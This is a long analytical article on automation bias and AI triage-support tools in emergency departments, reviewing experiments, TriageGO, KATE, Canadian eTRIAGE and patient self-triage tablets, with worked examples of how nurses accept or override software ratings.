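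As in triage, participants had to judge which patients were about to deteriorate. But they were monitoring patients remotely, so they could not ask a patient about her jaw or look at her colour. Nearly all the participants were students. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and software together, on cases that the software handles well, moderately and badly. A hospital following this advice would include several patients like Mrs Alder in its tests, even though such patients make up a tiny share of its visits.

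No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given emergency triage nurses a mixture of right and wrong acuity levels, with or without time pressure. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) examined time pressure with 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. Research on this kind of task suggests that a system's number influences people's estimates more when they are short of time. A triage nurse also has to deal with a crowd and interruptions, and chooses a category instead of estimating a percentage.

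In the pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, participants in series B had 45 seconds per case, while those in series A had no limit. The two groups accepted almost the same number of wrong recommendations (189 and 185 out of 374). This does not show that a time limit is harmless, because the groups saw different cases and 25 of the 34 people with the limit had more than ten years' experience, compared with 13 of the 34 without it. The group with the limit also left 50 decisions unrecorded, which the researchers counted as rejections, although a triage nurse can't leave the level blank.

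### How far accuracy fell among radiologists

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found much larger effects in an earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages, assuming they apply to those 40 images.

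| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

A radiologist who followed every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The inexperienced radiologists did worse because they were wrong on a fifth of the images where the suggestion was correct and rarely found the right answer where it was wrong. Telling them to trust the software less would have addressed only part of the problem.

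The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% measures the gap between correct and wrong advice, not the harm done by wrong advice alone. The researchers did not compare these results with radiologists working without AI, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. If, to take an invented figure, an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have been right 55% of the time, correct advice raised accuracy by about 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 35.

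In triage, the most dangerous wrong advice is false reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment on this kind of error. When the software missed a cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancer less often and for less time. A nurse who sees "level 4" on the screen might similarly ask the patient fewer questions.

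### Planted errors and real ones

Participants in these experiments saw far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in the main part of the mammography experiment, half the time in the earlier wound analysis and 52% of the time in the pilot by Choudhury and colleagues. For every 100 recommendations in that pilot, participants accepted about 26 wrong ones. If the software were right 95% of the time and people accepted correct and wrong advice at the pilot's rates, they would accept only 2.5 wrong recommendations per 100 but reject about 16 correct ones. With good software, rejecting correct advice could become the more common mistake, though not necessarily the more dangerous one.

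But people would probably not accept advice at the same rates. In their earlier paper, Kücking and colleagues cite research outside healthcare in which high reliability and long use of a system increased trust and reduced users' performance. A nurse who has seen 200 good suggestions in a row may check the next one less carefully than someone who has just lost ten points. An experiment in which the advice is often wrong can therefore overestimate the total harm while underestimating how often people follow a rare error.

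Real software's errors also follow patterns. It probably makes more of its mistakes on unusual patients, whom the nurse may also misjudge, while a researcher can attach a wrong suggestion to an easy case, where an alert nurse would catch it. Real software can also err repeatedly in the same direction. *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* (Gotkine, 2023) reports on an experiment in which clinicians judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy improved with standard AI models and fell with systematically biased ones.

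Test conditions change readers' behaviour even without AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of images with many more cancers than usual. Without AI, they found a much larger share of the cancers than the original screening had, but also raised many more false alarms. AI support reduced their sensitivity by 7%, raised their specificity by 28% and cut their reading time by 38%. Staff in a triage department with a long queue might welcome a similar time saving before they noticed the loss of sensitivity.

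In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classifies simulated reading experiments as sources of hypotheses rather than demonstrated effects. The review also covers a randomised Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 participants, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading. Wrong advice can therefore mislead radiologists in an experiment even when good software improves screening overall.

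### Whether experience protects

Experience only partly protected radiologists in the mammography experiment, where even the very experienced were wrong on more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. It protected the very experienced completely in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced stayed at 19. With so few readers in each group, one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could change the results.

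Years of work are only a rough measure of skill at a particular task. In the earlier wound analysis, people with certified wound-care training agreed with wrong suggestions 29% of the time, compared with 46% for those without it. Busch and colleagues report that formal wound-care qualifications predicted accuracy, but total years of experience did not consistently predict it. In the 2026 analysis, longer experience was associated with higher accuracy (odds ratio 1.89). Tajima cites this ratio as evidence that experience makes people less susceptible to wrong advice, but the ratio combines cases with correct and wrong advice, so more experienced people may just have been better at judging wounds.

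*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports a similar divide in diagnosing skin diseases. Non-experts deferred to a language model even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught its errors. In the pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, the gap in trust between correct and wrong recommendations was wider among people with more than ten years' experience and narrower on harder cases. Choudhury and colleagues treat both of these results as exploratory. If they hold up, experienced nurses would generally be better protected against wrong advice, but least protected in hard cases like Mrs Alder's.

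General training about AI may not replace skill in the task. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. Practice at recognising heart attacks without chest pain might protect a triage nurse against wrong advice better than a course on how algorithms fail, but nobody appears to have compared the two.

### Confidence and explanations

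Wrong advice is more dangerous if it also makes people more confident. EndoAI (2026) reports an experiment with medical students who had not yet begun their major clinical rotations. Some saw no explanation, some a correct AI-generated explanation and some a misleading one. The misleading explanations often drew false conclusions from accurate premises. Diagnostic accuracy was 21% with no explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one.

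Both correct and misleading explanations raised the students' confidence, but the correct ones barely improved their accuracy and the misleading ones cut it by more than half. This is the clearest evidence here that advice can cause overconfidence. However, the students had little clinical knowledge to check the explanations against, and the questions were very hard for them. A triage nurse would probably recognize more of the misleading explanations, at least for complaints he sees every day.

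Busch and colleagues found that people with high self-confidence judged wounds more accurately, so telling skilled nurses to doubt themselves could make them less accurate. Choudhury and colleagues also measured self-confidence, but as a general trait, with statements such as "I achieve the goals I set for myself". Neither result shows whether a suggestion from the system makes nurses more confident in a particular rating than they should be. To measure that, researchers would need to ask nurses how sure they are of each patient's triage level, with and without the suggestion, and compare their answers with how often they are right.

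In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a language model's answer at their second attempt at a case and its reasoning at the third. When the model's answer was biased, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect, although explanations might be expected to help people notice errors. As in the pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, participants tended to rate bad advice less favourably but were not fully protected from it. The estimates are extremely imprecise, so they give little indication of the size of the effect.

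*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports an experiment with a more favourable result. Recommended insulin doses alone did little to improve clinicians' accuracy, but doses with a reasonable explanation improved it significantly. The clinicians may have been unwilling to adopt advice that came without a reason.

Explanations may therefore make people more willing to accept good advice without making them better at rejecting bad advice. Their effect probably depends largely on whether the person can check them. The nurse can confirm "Aged 76, on a sulfonylurea, nausea without stomach pain" with Mrs Alder, but "Pattern typical of gastroenteritis" sounds like a second opinion and gives him nothing to confirm.

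Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The mammography experiment did not test any of these remedies. A probability could help a triage nurse treat a 55% suggestion differently from a 95% one, but only if the software is well calibrated.

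### Reading r and s from these results

In the model of missed emergencies, r (correct warnings accepted) and s (correct ratings given up) cover only patients on whom the nurse and the software disagree. The 84% and 50% acceptance rates from the pilot by Choudhury and colleagues also include cases in which the participant already agreed with the recommendation.

Suppose participants would have judged 60% of the cases correctly alone, both where the recommendation was right and where it was wrong. Even if they accepted every correct recommendation that matched their own view, they must have accepted at least 59% of those that contradicted it to reach 84% overall. So r could be anywhere from 59% to 100%. Similarly, s could be anywhere from 17% to 83%, depending on how many of the accepted errors they would have made anyway. These ranges are too wide for us to choose between the two orders of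 judgement.

The eye-tracking experiment comes closer to measuring s, because it concerns missed disease. If the 71% sensitivity is a fair estimate of what those radiologists would have found alone on the same images, they lost 45% of their correct findings to false reassurance. That is close to the 50% invented earlier for the AI-first display, but only by coincidence, so it does not validate that number for triage. The aneurysm study gives a similar figure for false alarms. Inexperienced readers abandoned at least 12 of their 19 correct "unremarkable" ratings (63%), while very experienced readers abandoned none on balance.

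In most of these experiments, participants saw the system's suggestion before answering, so the results apply mainly to AI-first displays. Making a provisional rating before seeing the suggestion can reduce the influence of wrong advice, but it also makes people slower to accept good advice.

Differences between people may matter as much as the averages. Busch and colleagues conclude that the people who gain most from AI are also the most vulnerable to it, so r and s tend to be high in the same people. Whether that is harmful depends on how well they perform alone. In the invented department, suppose two nurses each see the 500 urgent patients, with software that catches 85% of them and makes independent errors. Both nurses accept 90% of its correct warnings.

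A new nurse who catches 65% of urgent patients alone would miss 175. With the software he would miss about 90, even if he gave up all his correct ratings whenever it disagreed. An experienced nurse who catches 90% alone would miss 50, and the software would make her worse if she gave up more than 57% of her correct ratings when it disagreed. The same display could therefore help one nurse and harm another, and a hospital that measured only their combined error rate would not see the difference.

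## Hospital systems that advise the nurse during triage

Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore has used decision-support software at its triage desk since 2016. The researchers who built it called it HopScore and later e-triage, and the diagnostics company Beckman Coulter now sells it as TriageGO. The evidence comes from real patients and crowded shifts, unlike the evidence from experiments with planted errors. But the main evaluations compare the months before and after a hospital introduced the software, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of other changes.

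### How TriageGO produces a suggestion

The nurse questions and examines the patient as usual and types the findings into the electronic record. According to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), the software takes from the record the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, chief complaint, active medical problems and five vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure).

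That list does not include medicines, so the software can allow for Mrs Alder's diabetes if her record mentions it, but not for her beta blocker. This could matter because Sax, who led the Kaiser studies, suspects nurses would make fewer errors if they saw details such as high-risk medication, as she told Brooks in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*. The list also omits the nurse's free-text notes, which makes TriageGO's rating more independent of his opinion.

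*Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* (2017) tested an early version on 172,726 past visits. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each built from a random sample of past patients. One tree might split patients by oxygen saturation and then by age, while another starts with the complaint. The model averages the trees' predictions to get a probability.

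Each hospital gets a model trained on its own patients. Scott Levin, one of the developers, explains why in *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017). At Howard County General Hospital, patients who arrive by ambulance are usually quite sick compared with the others. At Johns Hopkins, some people take an ambulance because they need transport, so arriving by ambulance is a much weaker sign of how ill a patient is.

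The model estimates the probability of three outcomes: critical care, meaning that the patient dies in hospital or goes to intensive care; emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision to admit, discharge or transfer her; and admission to hospital.

These three outcomes miss some urgent patients. A young man with a severe allergic reaction who goes home the same day has none of them. In the model's training data he looks like a patient who could have waited, so his safety depends on the nurse or on a separate rule. The outcomes capture heart attacks better, at least under the definition in *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED*, a white paper that Beckman Coulter published in 2023. It counts cardiac catheterisation, which doctors use to reopen a blocked artery, as an emergency procedure if it takes place in an operating room.

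The software then converts the probabilities to an acuity level. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives Mrs Alder a 6% risk of critical care, a 4% risk of emergency surgery and a 55% chance of admission. If level 2 requires at least an 8% risk of either critical care or emergency surgery, her chance of admission puts her at level 3. If the threshold is only 5%, her risk of critical care puts her at level 2. The real thresholds are a trade secret, and Beckman Coulter removed them from the diagram in its white paper. A nurse who sees "level 3" therefore can't tell whether the patient was just below the threshold for level 2 or far below it.

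The white paper also shows a target distribution of patients across the five levels, beside the hospital's old distribution under ESI. The developers wanted fewer patients at level 3, where 65 to 70% of Johns Hopkins patients had been placed. After a year with the software, according to the 2017 article, level 3 had shrunk to 50% of patients, and level 5 had grown from under 1% to almost 10%. These changes partly result from where the developers set the thresholds. They show that nurses mostly accepted the new distribution, but not that it was safer.

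The nurse sees the level and a short explanation in plain language. The software generates the explanation from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the inputs that produced it. For example, suppose a model has only two inputs, age and complaint, and the average patient has a 3% risk. For a 76-year-old woman, age alone raises the estimate to 5%, her complaint alone raises it to 4%, and the two together raise it to 8%. Her age adds 2 points if it is included first and 4 points if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. Her complaint adds 1 or 3 points, an average of 2. The two values add up to the full 5-point rise.

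The screen could then show the patient's age as the main reason for the suggestion. The nurse can check that the age and complaint are correct, but this kind of explanation covers only the data the model received.

### Whether the nurse rates the patient first

Beckman Coulter's product page, *TriageGO*, advertises "no change in workflow at intake". That is consistent with how nurses collect information, but it doesn't show whether they decide on a triage level before seeing the software's.

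Jeremiah Hinson, an emergency physician who worked on the tool at Johns Hopkins, told Brooks that the nurse enters the patient's details and moves to the next screen. Meanwhile, the software calculates the probabilities and recommends a level, with its main reasons. The nurse then agrees or enters a different number. Levin described the same order in 2017. According to the white paper, the recommendation appears in the acuity section of the patient's record. At the three departments in the largest recent evaluation, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), nurses saw the suggestion before answering whether they agreed and what level they would assign.

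None of these accounts describes the nurse recording a provisional rating before seeing the software's, so TriageGO is an AI-first display. The early trial described in *HopScore*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funded the work, may be an exception. Nurses in the trial accepted or overrode the software's level and also assigned an ESI level, but the summary does not give the order of the two ratings.

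The software makes its suggestion fairly late, after the nurse has met Mrs Alder, chosen a complaint and taken her vital signs. By then it can only discourage questions he hasn't yet asked, such as one about her jaw.

Hinson also told Brooks that most hospitals using the tool let nurses move only one level up or down from its recommendation. The tool therefore limits the nurse's authority as well as influencing his judgement. If it recommends level 4 and he is convinced that Mrs Alder is having a heart attack, he can raise her only to level 3, which he thinks is not urgent enough. He can still order an ECG or fetch a doctor.

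In the model of missed emergencies, s is the share of correct ratings given up. The one-level limit sets s to 1 for every urgent patient whom the software puts at level 4 or 5, however good the nurse's judgement is. Levin and colleagues say nurses keep their autonomy and are free to depart from the recommendation, but at these hospitals they can depart from it by only one level. A hospital that wants to prevent careless overrides could limit how far nurses may lower a patient's urgency and let them raise it as far as they like.

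### Before and after at three departments

The main evaluation is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025). Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before and after TriageGO was introduced at each of three emergency departments in one health system in the north-eastern United States, covering 174,648 visits. Levin and colleagues later reported the length of stay and the number of visits at each triage level, from which the shares in the table are calculated.

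| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-care patients rated level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| All visits rated level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| All visits rated level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| All visits rated level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time from arrival to the initial care area | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The first two rows are the most encouraging. Of every 100 patients who went on to die in hospital or need intensive care, nurses with TriageGO rated about four more as urgent than nurses had before, which cut the number missed by a fifth. Nurses put about 22,700 patients in the top two levels in both periods, although the second had nearly 8,000 more visits. If they had only become more cautious, they would have caught more critically ill patients but also rated more people as urgent. If the patients in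 the two periods were similar, nurses with TriageGO were better at identifying those who were critically ill.

They did not get better at identifying patients who needed emergency surgery, although this is one of the two risks that the software uses to recommend level 1 or 2. Some surgical patients may look well and have normal vital signs when they arrive, which would leave both the nurse and the model with little evidence that these patients need surgery.

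The large increase in low-acuity ratings needs more scrutiny. Nurses put 32,300 of the later patients at level 4 or 5, about 10,500 more than they would have at the old rate. Most of these extra patients probably had minor problems and benefited from a faster stream. But the sensitivity figure can't confirm that the change was safe, because it measures only the share of critically ill patients put at level 1 or 2. If a nurse would once have put a critically ill patient at level 3 and now puts her at level 4, she counts as a miss in both periods and the figure stays the same.

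According to Jikguard, older patients also became more common in the high-acuity group, which would help Mrs Alder, and chest pain became more common in the low-acuity group. Much chest pain has a harmless cause, but a hospital that assigns more of these patients to lower levels would be wise to keep a fixed rule that they get an ECG whatever their level.

#### The time savings

The median that fell from 12 to 8 minutes measures the time from a patient's arrival until she reaches the place where her care begins. It includes any queue for the nurse and any wait for a space as well as the assessment, so the fall does not mean that triage itself became four minutes shorter. Low-acuity patients often go to areas where they don't need a bed, and sending more of them there could shorten the median even if each assessment took half a minute longer.

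Levin said in 2017 that triage at Johns Hopkins had become faster, taking less than five minutes. He gave no measurements in that interview, but attributed the change to the software searching patients' medical histories, which nurses generally have no time to do. That search would not save time for nurses who never read the histories. They might save time by deliberating less, but whether that is good depends on what they would otherwise have noticed.

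Levin and colleagues report that Taylor and colleagues, after adjusting for other differences between the two periods, attributed 15.6 minutes of the 19-minute drop in median stay to the software. AHRQ reports that in the earlier Johns Hopkins trial, patients saw a clinician 10 minutes sooner and doctors decided on admission 58 minutes sooner, but the time from arrival to discharge did not change. So there is some evidence that the software speeds up the early stages of a visit, but less evidence that it reliably shortens the whole visit.

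#### Other explanations for the improvement

The health system did not randomise departments, shifts or nurses, so anything else that changed around the same time, including the season, could explain part of the results. Departments started using TriageGO on different dates between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023. For a department that started on the first date, the "before" period ran from late November to mid-May and the "after" period from mid-May to mid-November. For one that started on the last date, the periods were October to early April and April to early October. Both comparisons therefore put winter in the "before" period and summer in the "after" period. Winter infections fill hospital beds, which makes emergency patients wait longer. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge seasonal trends as a limitation, and statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers have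 measured.

Training may also explain some of the improvement, if the three departments followed Beckman Coulter's advice. In its white paper, the company recommends that hospitals recruit nurse champions, keep educating staff after the launch, and show them figures on acuity levels and rates of agreement with the software. Regular education improves triage accuracy even without software, according to research that Brooks cites. Showing staff the agreement rates could also push nurses to agree more often, whether or not the software is right.

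The manufacturer funded the study, and some of the tool's evaluators have a financial interest in it. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins develops electronic triage tool to better prioritize ED patients* reports that Levin co-founded and held equity in StoCastic, the start-up that first offered the tool, and that he and Gabor Kelen, who directs emergency medicine at Johns Hopkins, were entitled to royalties. The 2026 economic study has authors at Danaher, which owns Beckman Coulter, and at Radiometer, another Danaher business. These ties don't make the results wrong, and Taylor and colleagues did publish the disappointing finding on surgery. Still, the ties are a good reason for an independent group to repeat the study, ideally with hospitals adopting the software in random order.

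Even a perfect version of this study could not show whether the same software would have caught more or fewer emergencies if nurses had recorded a rating first, because it would compare an AI-first display with no software. Taylor and colleagues also judged nurses' ratings by what later happened to patients, but did not establish whether patients did better because of the software.

### Nurses who often agreed with the software

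In 2017, nurses at Johns Hopkins accepted the software's level 85% of the time and overrode it, giving a reason, the other 15%. AHRQ reports similar agreement, 80%, between the software and nurses' ESI levels. The white paper reports that consistency between nurses rose from under 60% in a multinational study of ESI to 70–85% at Johns Hopkins with TriageGO. But this rise isn't evidence of accuracy, because nurses who all see the same suggestion tend to give the same answer, even when the suggestion is wrong.

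Taylor and colleagues compared nurses by how often they agreed with TriageGO. Nurses who agreed often generally did better than the software would have done alone, while those who agreed less often did worse than the software on every measure.

The study does not show that nurses should follow the software more, because it did not randomise them to agree with it. Skilled nurses would agree with good software more often even if they never looked at it. Suppose the software catches 85% of urgent patients, one nurse catches 90% and another catches 65%. Both nurses ignore the software, and all errors are independent. The first nurse and the software both catch 76.5% of urgent patients and both miss 1.5%, so they agree on 78% of them. By the same calculation, the second nurse and the software agree on 60.5%. The nurse who agrees more often with the software outperforms it, and the nurse who agrees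 less often underperforms it. The study's pattern can therefore appear even when the software has no influence on the nurses.

Taylor and colleagues raise a similar possibility in the passage that Jikguard quotes. The high-agreement nurses may already have had better clinical judgement, which would have helped them decide when to follow the software. The two groups may also have seen different patients. A nurse who works mostly at night, or who sees many people with no medical history on record, could disagree with the software more often because her patients are harder to rate.

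When a nurse's final level matches the software's, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in their accuracy on the same patients must come from cases where the nurse overrode the software. If the high-agreement nurses were more accurate than the software on the patients they rated, their overrides must have improved accuracy overall, and the low-agreement nurses' overrides must have reduced it. Pressing the high-agreement nurses to agree more would make them less accurate. The low-agreement nurses might improve if they overrode the software less, but some of their overrides were presumably right, and a general instruction to trust the software could suppress those too.

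A hospital could learn more by reviewing overrides than by counting them. Nurses at Johns Hopkins already record why they override, and the developers use the reasons to improve the model. Reviewers could compare the reasons with what happened to the patients. Sophia Henry, the triage coordinator at Johns Hopkins, gives an example in which the computer rates a patient as a solid level 4, but the nurse can see that she looks sicker than that. Outcomes might support this kind of override, because the software has no input for how a patient looks.

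Henry also says in the white paper that TriageGO builds novice nurses' confidence. This could help if novices tend to doubt correct ratings, but it could be a risk if the suggestion makes them surer of wrong ones. The study did not determine which happens, and the experiments with misleading explanations suggest that advice can raise confidence while lowering accuracy.

### KATE at UMass Memorial

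Mednition's KATE suggests an ESI level instead of using its own risk categories. Brooks reports that more than 20 health systems use KATE and that the Emergency Nurses Association, which bought the ESI in 2019, is a Mednition partner.

UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts began piloting KATE at two emergency departments in February 2023 and then extended it to all five, according to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*. The software uses the intake form, the nurse's notes and, for patients already in the system, their medical record. If a patient with a fever doesn't mention that she has sickle cell disease, KATE can find it in her record and flag the higher risk. It also looks for early signs of sepsis and flags errors in the data nurses enter.

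The only figures on accuracy come from Ken Shanahan, the senior director of emergency medicine, who told TechTarget that the accuracy of ESI levels had risen from about 55% to between 65% and 70%. He did not say how the hospital judged accuracy, over what period or for how many patients. The rise is promising if independent reviewers checked the ratings, but if the hospital counted a rating as accurate when it matched KATE's, the rise might show only that nurses' ratings had moved closer to KATE's.

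Shanahan also reported that fewer patients left without being seen and that staff filed fewer risk reports about triage. He acknowledged that UMass Memorial was running other improvement projects at the same time. It had also sought new technology because admitted patients were filling its emergency rooms after the COVID-19 crisis. If a hospital adopts software when its waiting times are at their worst, they will often improve afterwards even if the software has no effect.

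In the first few weeks, a nurse disagreed with KATE about how ill a patient was, and about 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. The nurse concluded that KATE had detected something she had missed, and Shanahan said the incident won the staff over. The nurse may well have been right, but people don't tell stories about false alarms, and more than two-thirds of the software's warnings in the invented emergency department were wrong. An event like this would probably make nurses accept more of the software's correct warnings and also more of its false reassurance.

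TechTarget's account doesn't establish whether nurses at UMass Memorial choose a triage level before they see KATE's. A nurse can disagree with KATE's suggestion whether they see it before or after choosing a level. Managers promised nurses the final say and told them they wouldn't get into trouble for overriding KATE, which may have made them more willing to disagree than nurses in hospitals without such a promise. UMass Memorial could measure KATE's effect more convincingly by hiding its suggestion on randomly chosen shifts and having reviewers rate the same patients without knowing which shifts those were.

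### Canadian nurses who corrected a computer's rating

Computers were producing triage levels in Canada well before hospitals began to use machine learning for this. One program, eTRIAGE, applies the written rules of the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale to generate a level, and doesn't learn from patients' outcomes. The nurse can override the level with an explanation such as "impression of higher acuity". According to *Effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system* (2007), earlier research had found that eTRIAGE did not lengthen assessments and that nurses who used it agreed with an expert standard more often than nurses who worked from memory.

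A later study, summarised in Physician's Weekly, examined what happened when nurses changed such ratings. At one large referral hospital, a computer application of the Canadian scale rated 229,744 adult visits, and nurses changed 19,566 of the ratings, or 8.5%. Most changes raised the urgency level. For the visits with changed ratings, the researchers checked whether the nurse's level or the computer's better matched later admissions, intensive care consultations and deaths.

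The nurses' levels matched patients' outcomes better than the computer's, most clearly for the less urgent patients. Patients the nurses put at level 4 or 5 had fewer admissions, intensive care consultations and deaths than patients the computer put there. At levels 1 and 2, these outcomes were at least as common under the nurses' ratings as under the computer's, so when nurses moved patients up, they did not fill the top levels with people who could have waited.

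This doesn't mean the changes prevented any deaths. Suppose the computer puts 100 patients at level 4 and five of them are seriously ill. If a nurse raises ten patients to level 3 or above, including three of the five, two seriously ill patients remain among the 90 at level 4. The rate there falls from 5% to 2.2%, although the same five people are ill. The lower rate does show that the nurse chose well, because raising ten patients at random would usually have left it at about 5%.

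The nurses' ratings may also have influenced the outcomes the researchers used to check them. A patient with a more urgent level sees a doctor sooner, and the doctor sees the level. Brooks reports that some studies have linked over-triage to unnecessary admissions. Such an influence would make nurses' upward changes look more accurate than they were. It would probably affect admissions and intensive care consultations more than deaths, since a doctor's expectations can easily lead to an admission, whereas earlier treatment should make a death less likely.

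The study is nevertheless good evidence that nurses can correct a system that rates patients first. Some of the patients they moved up belong in group N of the earlier model, the urgent patients whom only the nurse would catch. If the computer's rating had been final, those patients would have waited at the wrong level. The finding may not apply to TriageGO or KATE, because a rule-based program probably makes cruder errors, which are easier to spot, than a model trained on outcomes.

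Nurses overrode the Canadian program 8.5% of the time, while nurses at Johns Hopkins overrode e-triage 15% of the time. The scales, patients and hospitals all differed, so the gap is weak evidence of which group relied more on the computer. The way each system records a level may contribute to the gap. In the Canadian system, the computer had already assigned a level, and the nurse had to change it to override it. TriageGO only recommends a level, and the nurse has to enter it, which gives the nurse at least a moment to consider whether it is right.

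Nurses left the other 210,178 Canadian ratings unchanged. They presumably agreed with many of them. In other cases, a nurse may have thought the patient looked worse than the computer's rating indicated but left it unchanged because the department was busy or the rating seemed definitive. The records don't show which ratings nurses agreed with, because nurses did not enter their own before seeing the computer's.

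## Systems that question and sort patients before a nurse sees them

Nurses using TriageGO, KATE or the Canadian programs met patients before the software rated them. With AI pre-screening, the software rates patients first, and its rating helps set their place in the line for a nurse. In some designs, the rating also determines where they go, which may not be the emergency department.

Most of the tools that hospitals have installed to question and sort patients before a nurse sees them follow fixed question trees and do not learn from past patient data. Their results are still relevant to AI-first triage because much of the risk comes from acting on a rating before a nurse has assessed the patient.

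### From the tablet to the queue

eTriage, which the British company eConsult sells, is live at 19 sites according to eConsult's *What is eTriage?*. University Hospitals Birmingham's *eTriage Standard Operating Procedure* sets out how one group of hospitals uses it. A "navigation nurse" meets every walk-in patient at the door, sends anyone visibly ill straight to treatment and redirects some others. The rest go to an iPad, where they enter their details and complaint and answer clinical questions, with some answers prompting further questions. The form takes 5.5 minutes on average.

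The software then gives a score from E-1 (medical emergency) to E-5 (non-urgent), matched to the Manchester scale. It sends the score and a summary of the patient's answers to the hospital's records. A healthcare assistant measures vital signs within 15 minutes of arrival if possible. The triage nurse chooses whom to call next based on each patient's score, complaint and waiting time. The nurse then reads the summary, assesses the patient and enters a final level from 1 to 5.

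The form takes time that a very urgent patient may not have. Birmingham aims to assess patients at Manchester level 2 within 10 minutes, but the form and the data transfer can take seven of those minutes. The transfer alone takes up to 90 seconds for most patients. The hospital would also need more than one tablet if 12 patients an hour each took 5.5 minutes, because together they would use 66 minutes of tablet time every hour.

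Suppose Mrs Alder walks in, talking normally, and the navigation nurse points her to a tablet. She selects "nausea" and answers questions about her stomach, and the software returns E-4. The triage nurse may not meet her until other patients have gone ahead of her, whereas a nurse with an AI-first display would have her in front of him and could correct the level at once.

The nurse also receives a history that the system has already filtered. If the summary reads "nausea since this morning, no pain", he can still ask the patient about her jaw, but he may feel less need to because the history looks complete. Birmingham expects the system to save nursing time, among other benefits, and a nurse can save time by skipping questions that the tablet seems to have covered.

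Some departments may have no nurse at the door. A poster from Health Education England shows a typical eTriage flow in which the patient uses the tablet first. A streaming nurse then reviews the answers and directs the patient to a department or elsewhere, such as a pharmacy, a GP or home. In this flow, the nurse would decide where Mrs Alder goes largely from what she typed.

### How often patients' answers produce the wrong level

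Few researchers have tested these tools on real emergency patients. Lammila-Escalera, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Efficacy of Digital Check-in and Triage Kiosks in Emergency Departments*, searched twenty years of research and found five eligible studies, two of which examined safety. One was a Canadian pilot with 429 patients. The other, *Agreement and validity of electronic patient self-triage (eTriage) with nurse triage* (Dickson, Dewar and colleagues), compared eTriage with nurses' ratings for 25,333 visits to two British departments.

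In *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application*, Önler, Serin and Caglar (2026) had 2,274 patients at a Turkish university hospital use a tablet app. Emergency doctors then rated the patients without seeing the app's result. The app did not affect anyone's care.

| Tool | Same level as staff | Less urgent than staff | More urgent than staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| eTriage, two British departments | 30.7% | 10.1% | 59.2% |
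| Tablet questionnaire, Canadian pilot | 27.0% | 8.0% | 65.0% |
| Tablet app, Turkish hospital | 42.6% | 6.3% | 51.1% |

All three tools rated more than half of patients as more urgent than staff did. Staff make mistakes too, so Dickson and colleagues also compared eTriage's and the nurses' ratings with patients' outcomes. eTriage identified 88.5% of patients with high-acuity outcomes, and the nurses identified 53.8%. The width of the confidence intervals (78 to 95% and 41 to 66%) suggests that each figure is based on only about 60 patients.

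Some of eTriage's advantage probably comes from rating so many people as urgent. Its specificity for predicting low-risk patients was also higher than the nurses' (88.5% against 80.6%), but this may have the same cause, because a tool that rates few patients as low-risk has few chances to do so wrongly.

An assessment can be classed as safe even when it under-triages the patient. *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* compared a Finnish online symptom checker with nurses and classed 97.6% of 877 assessments as safe. By the study's own ratio, the checker under-triaged about 15% of cases, so most of those cases must have been classed as safe.

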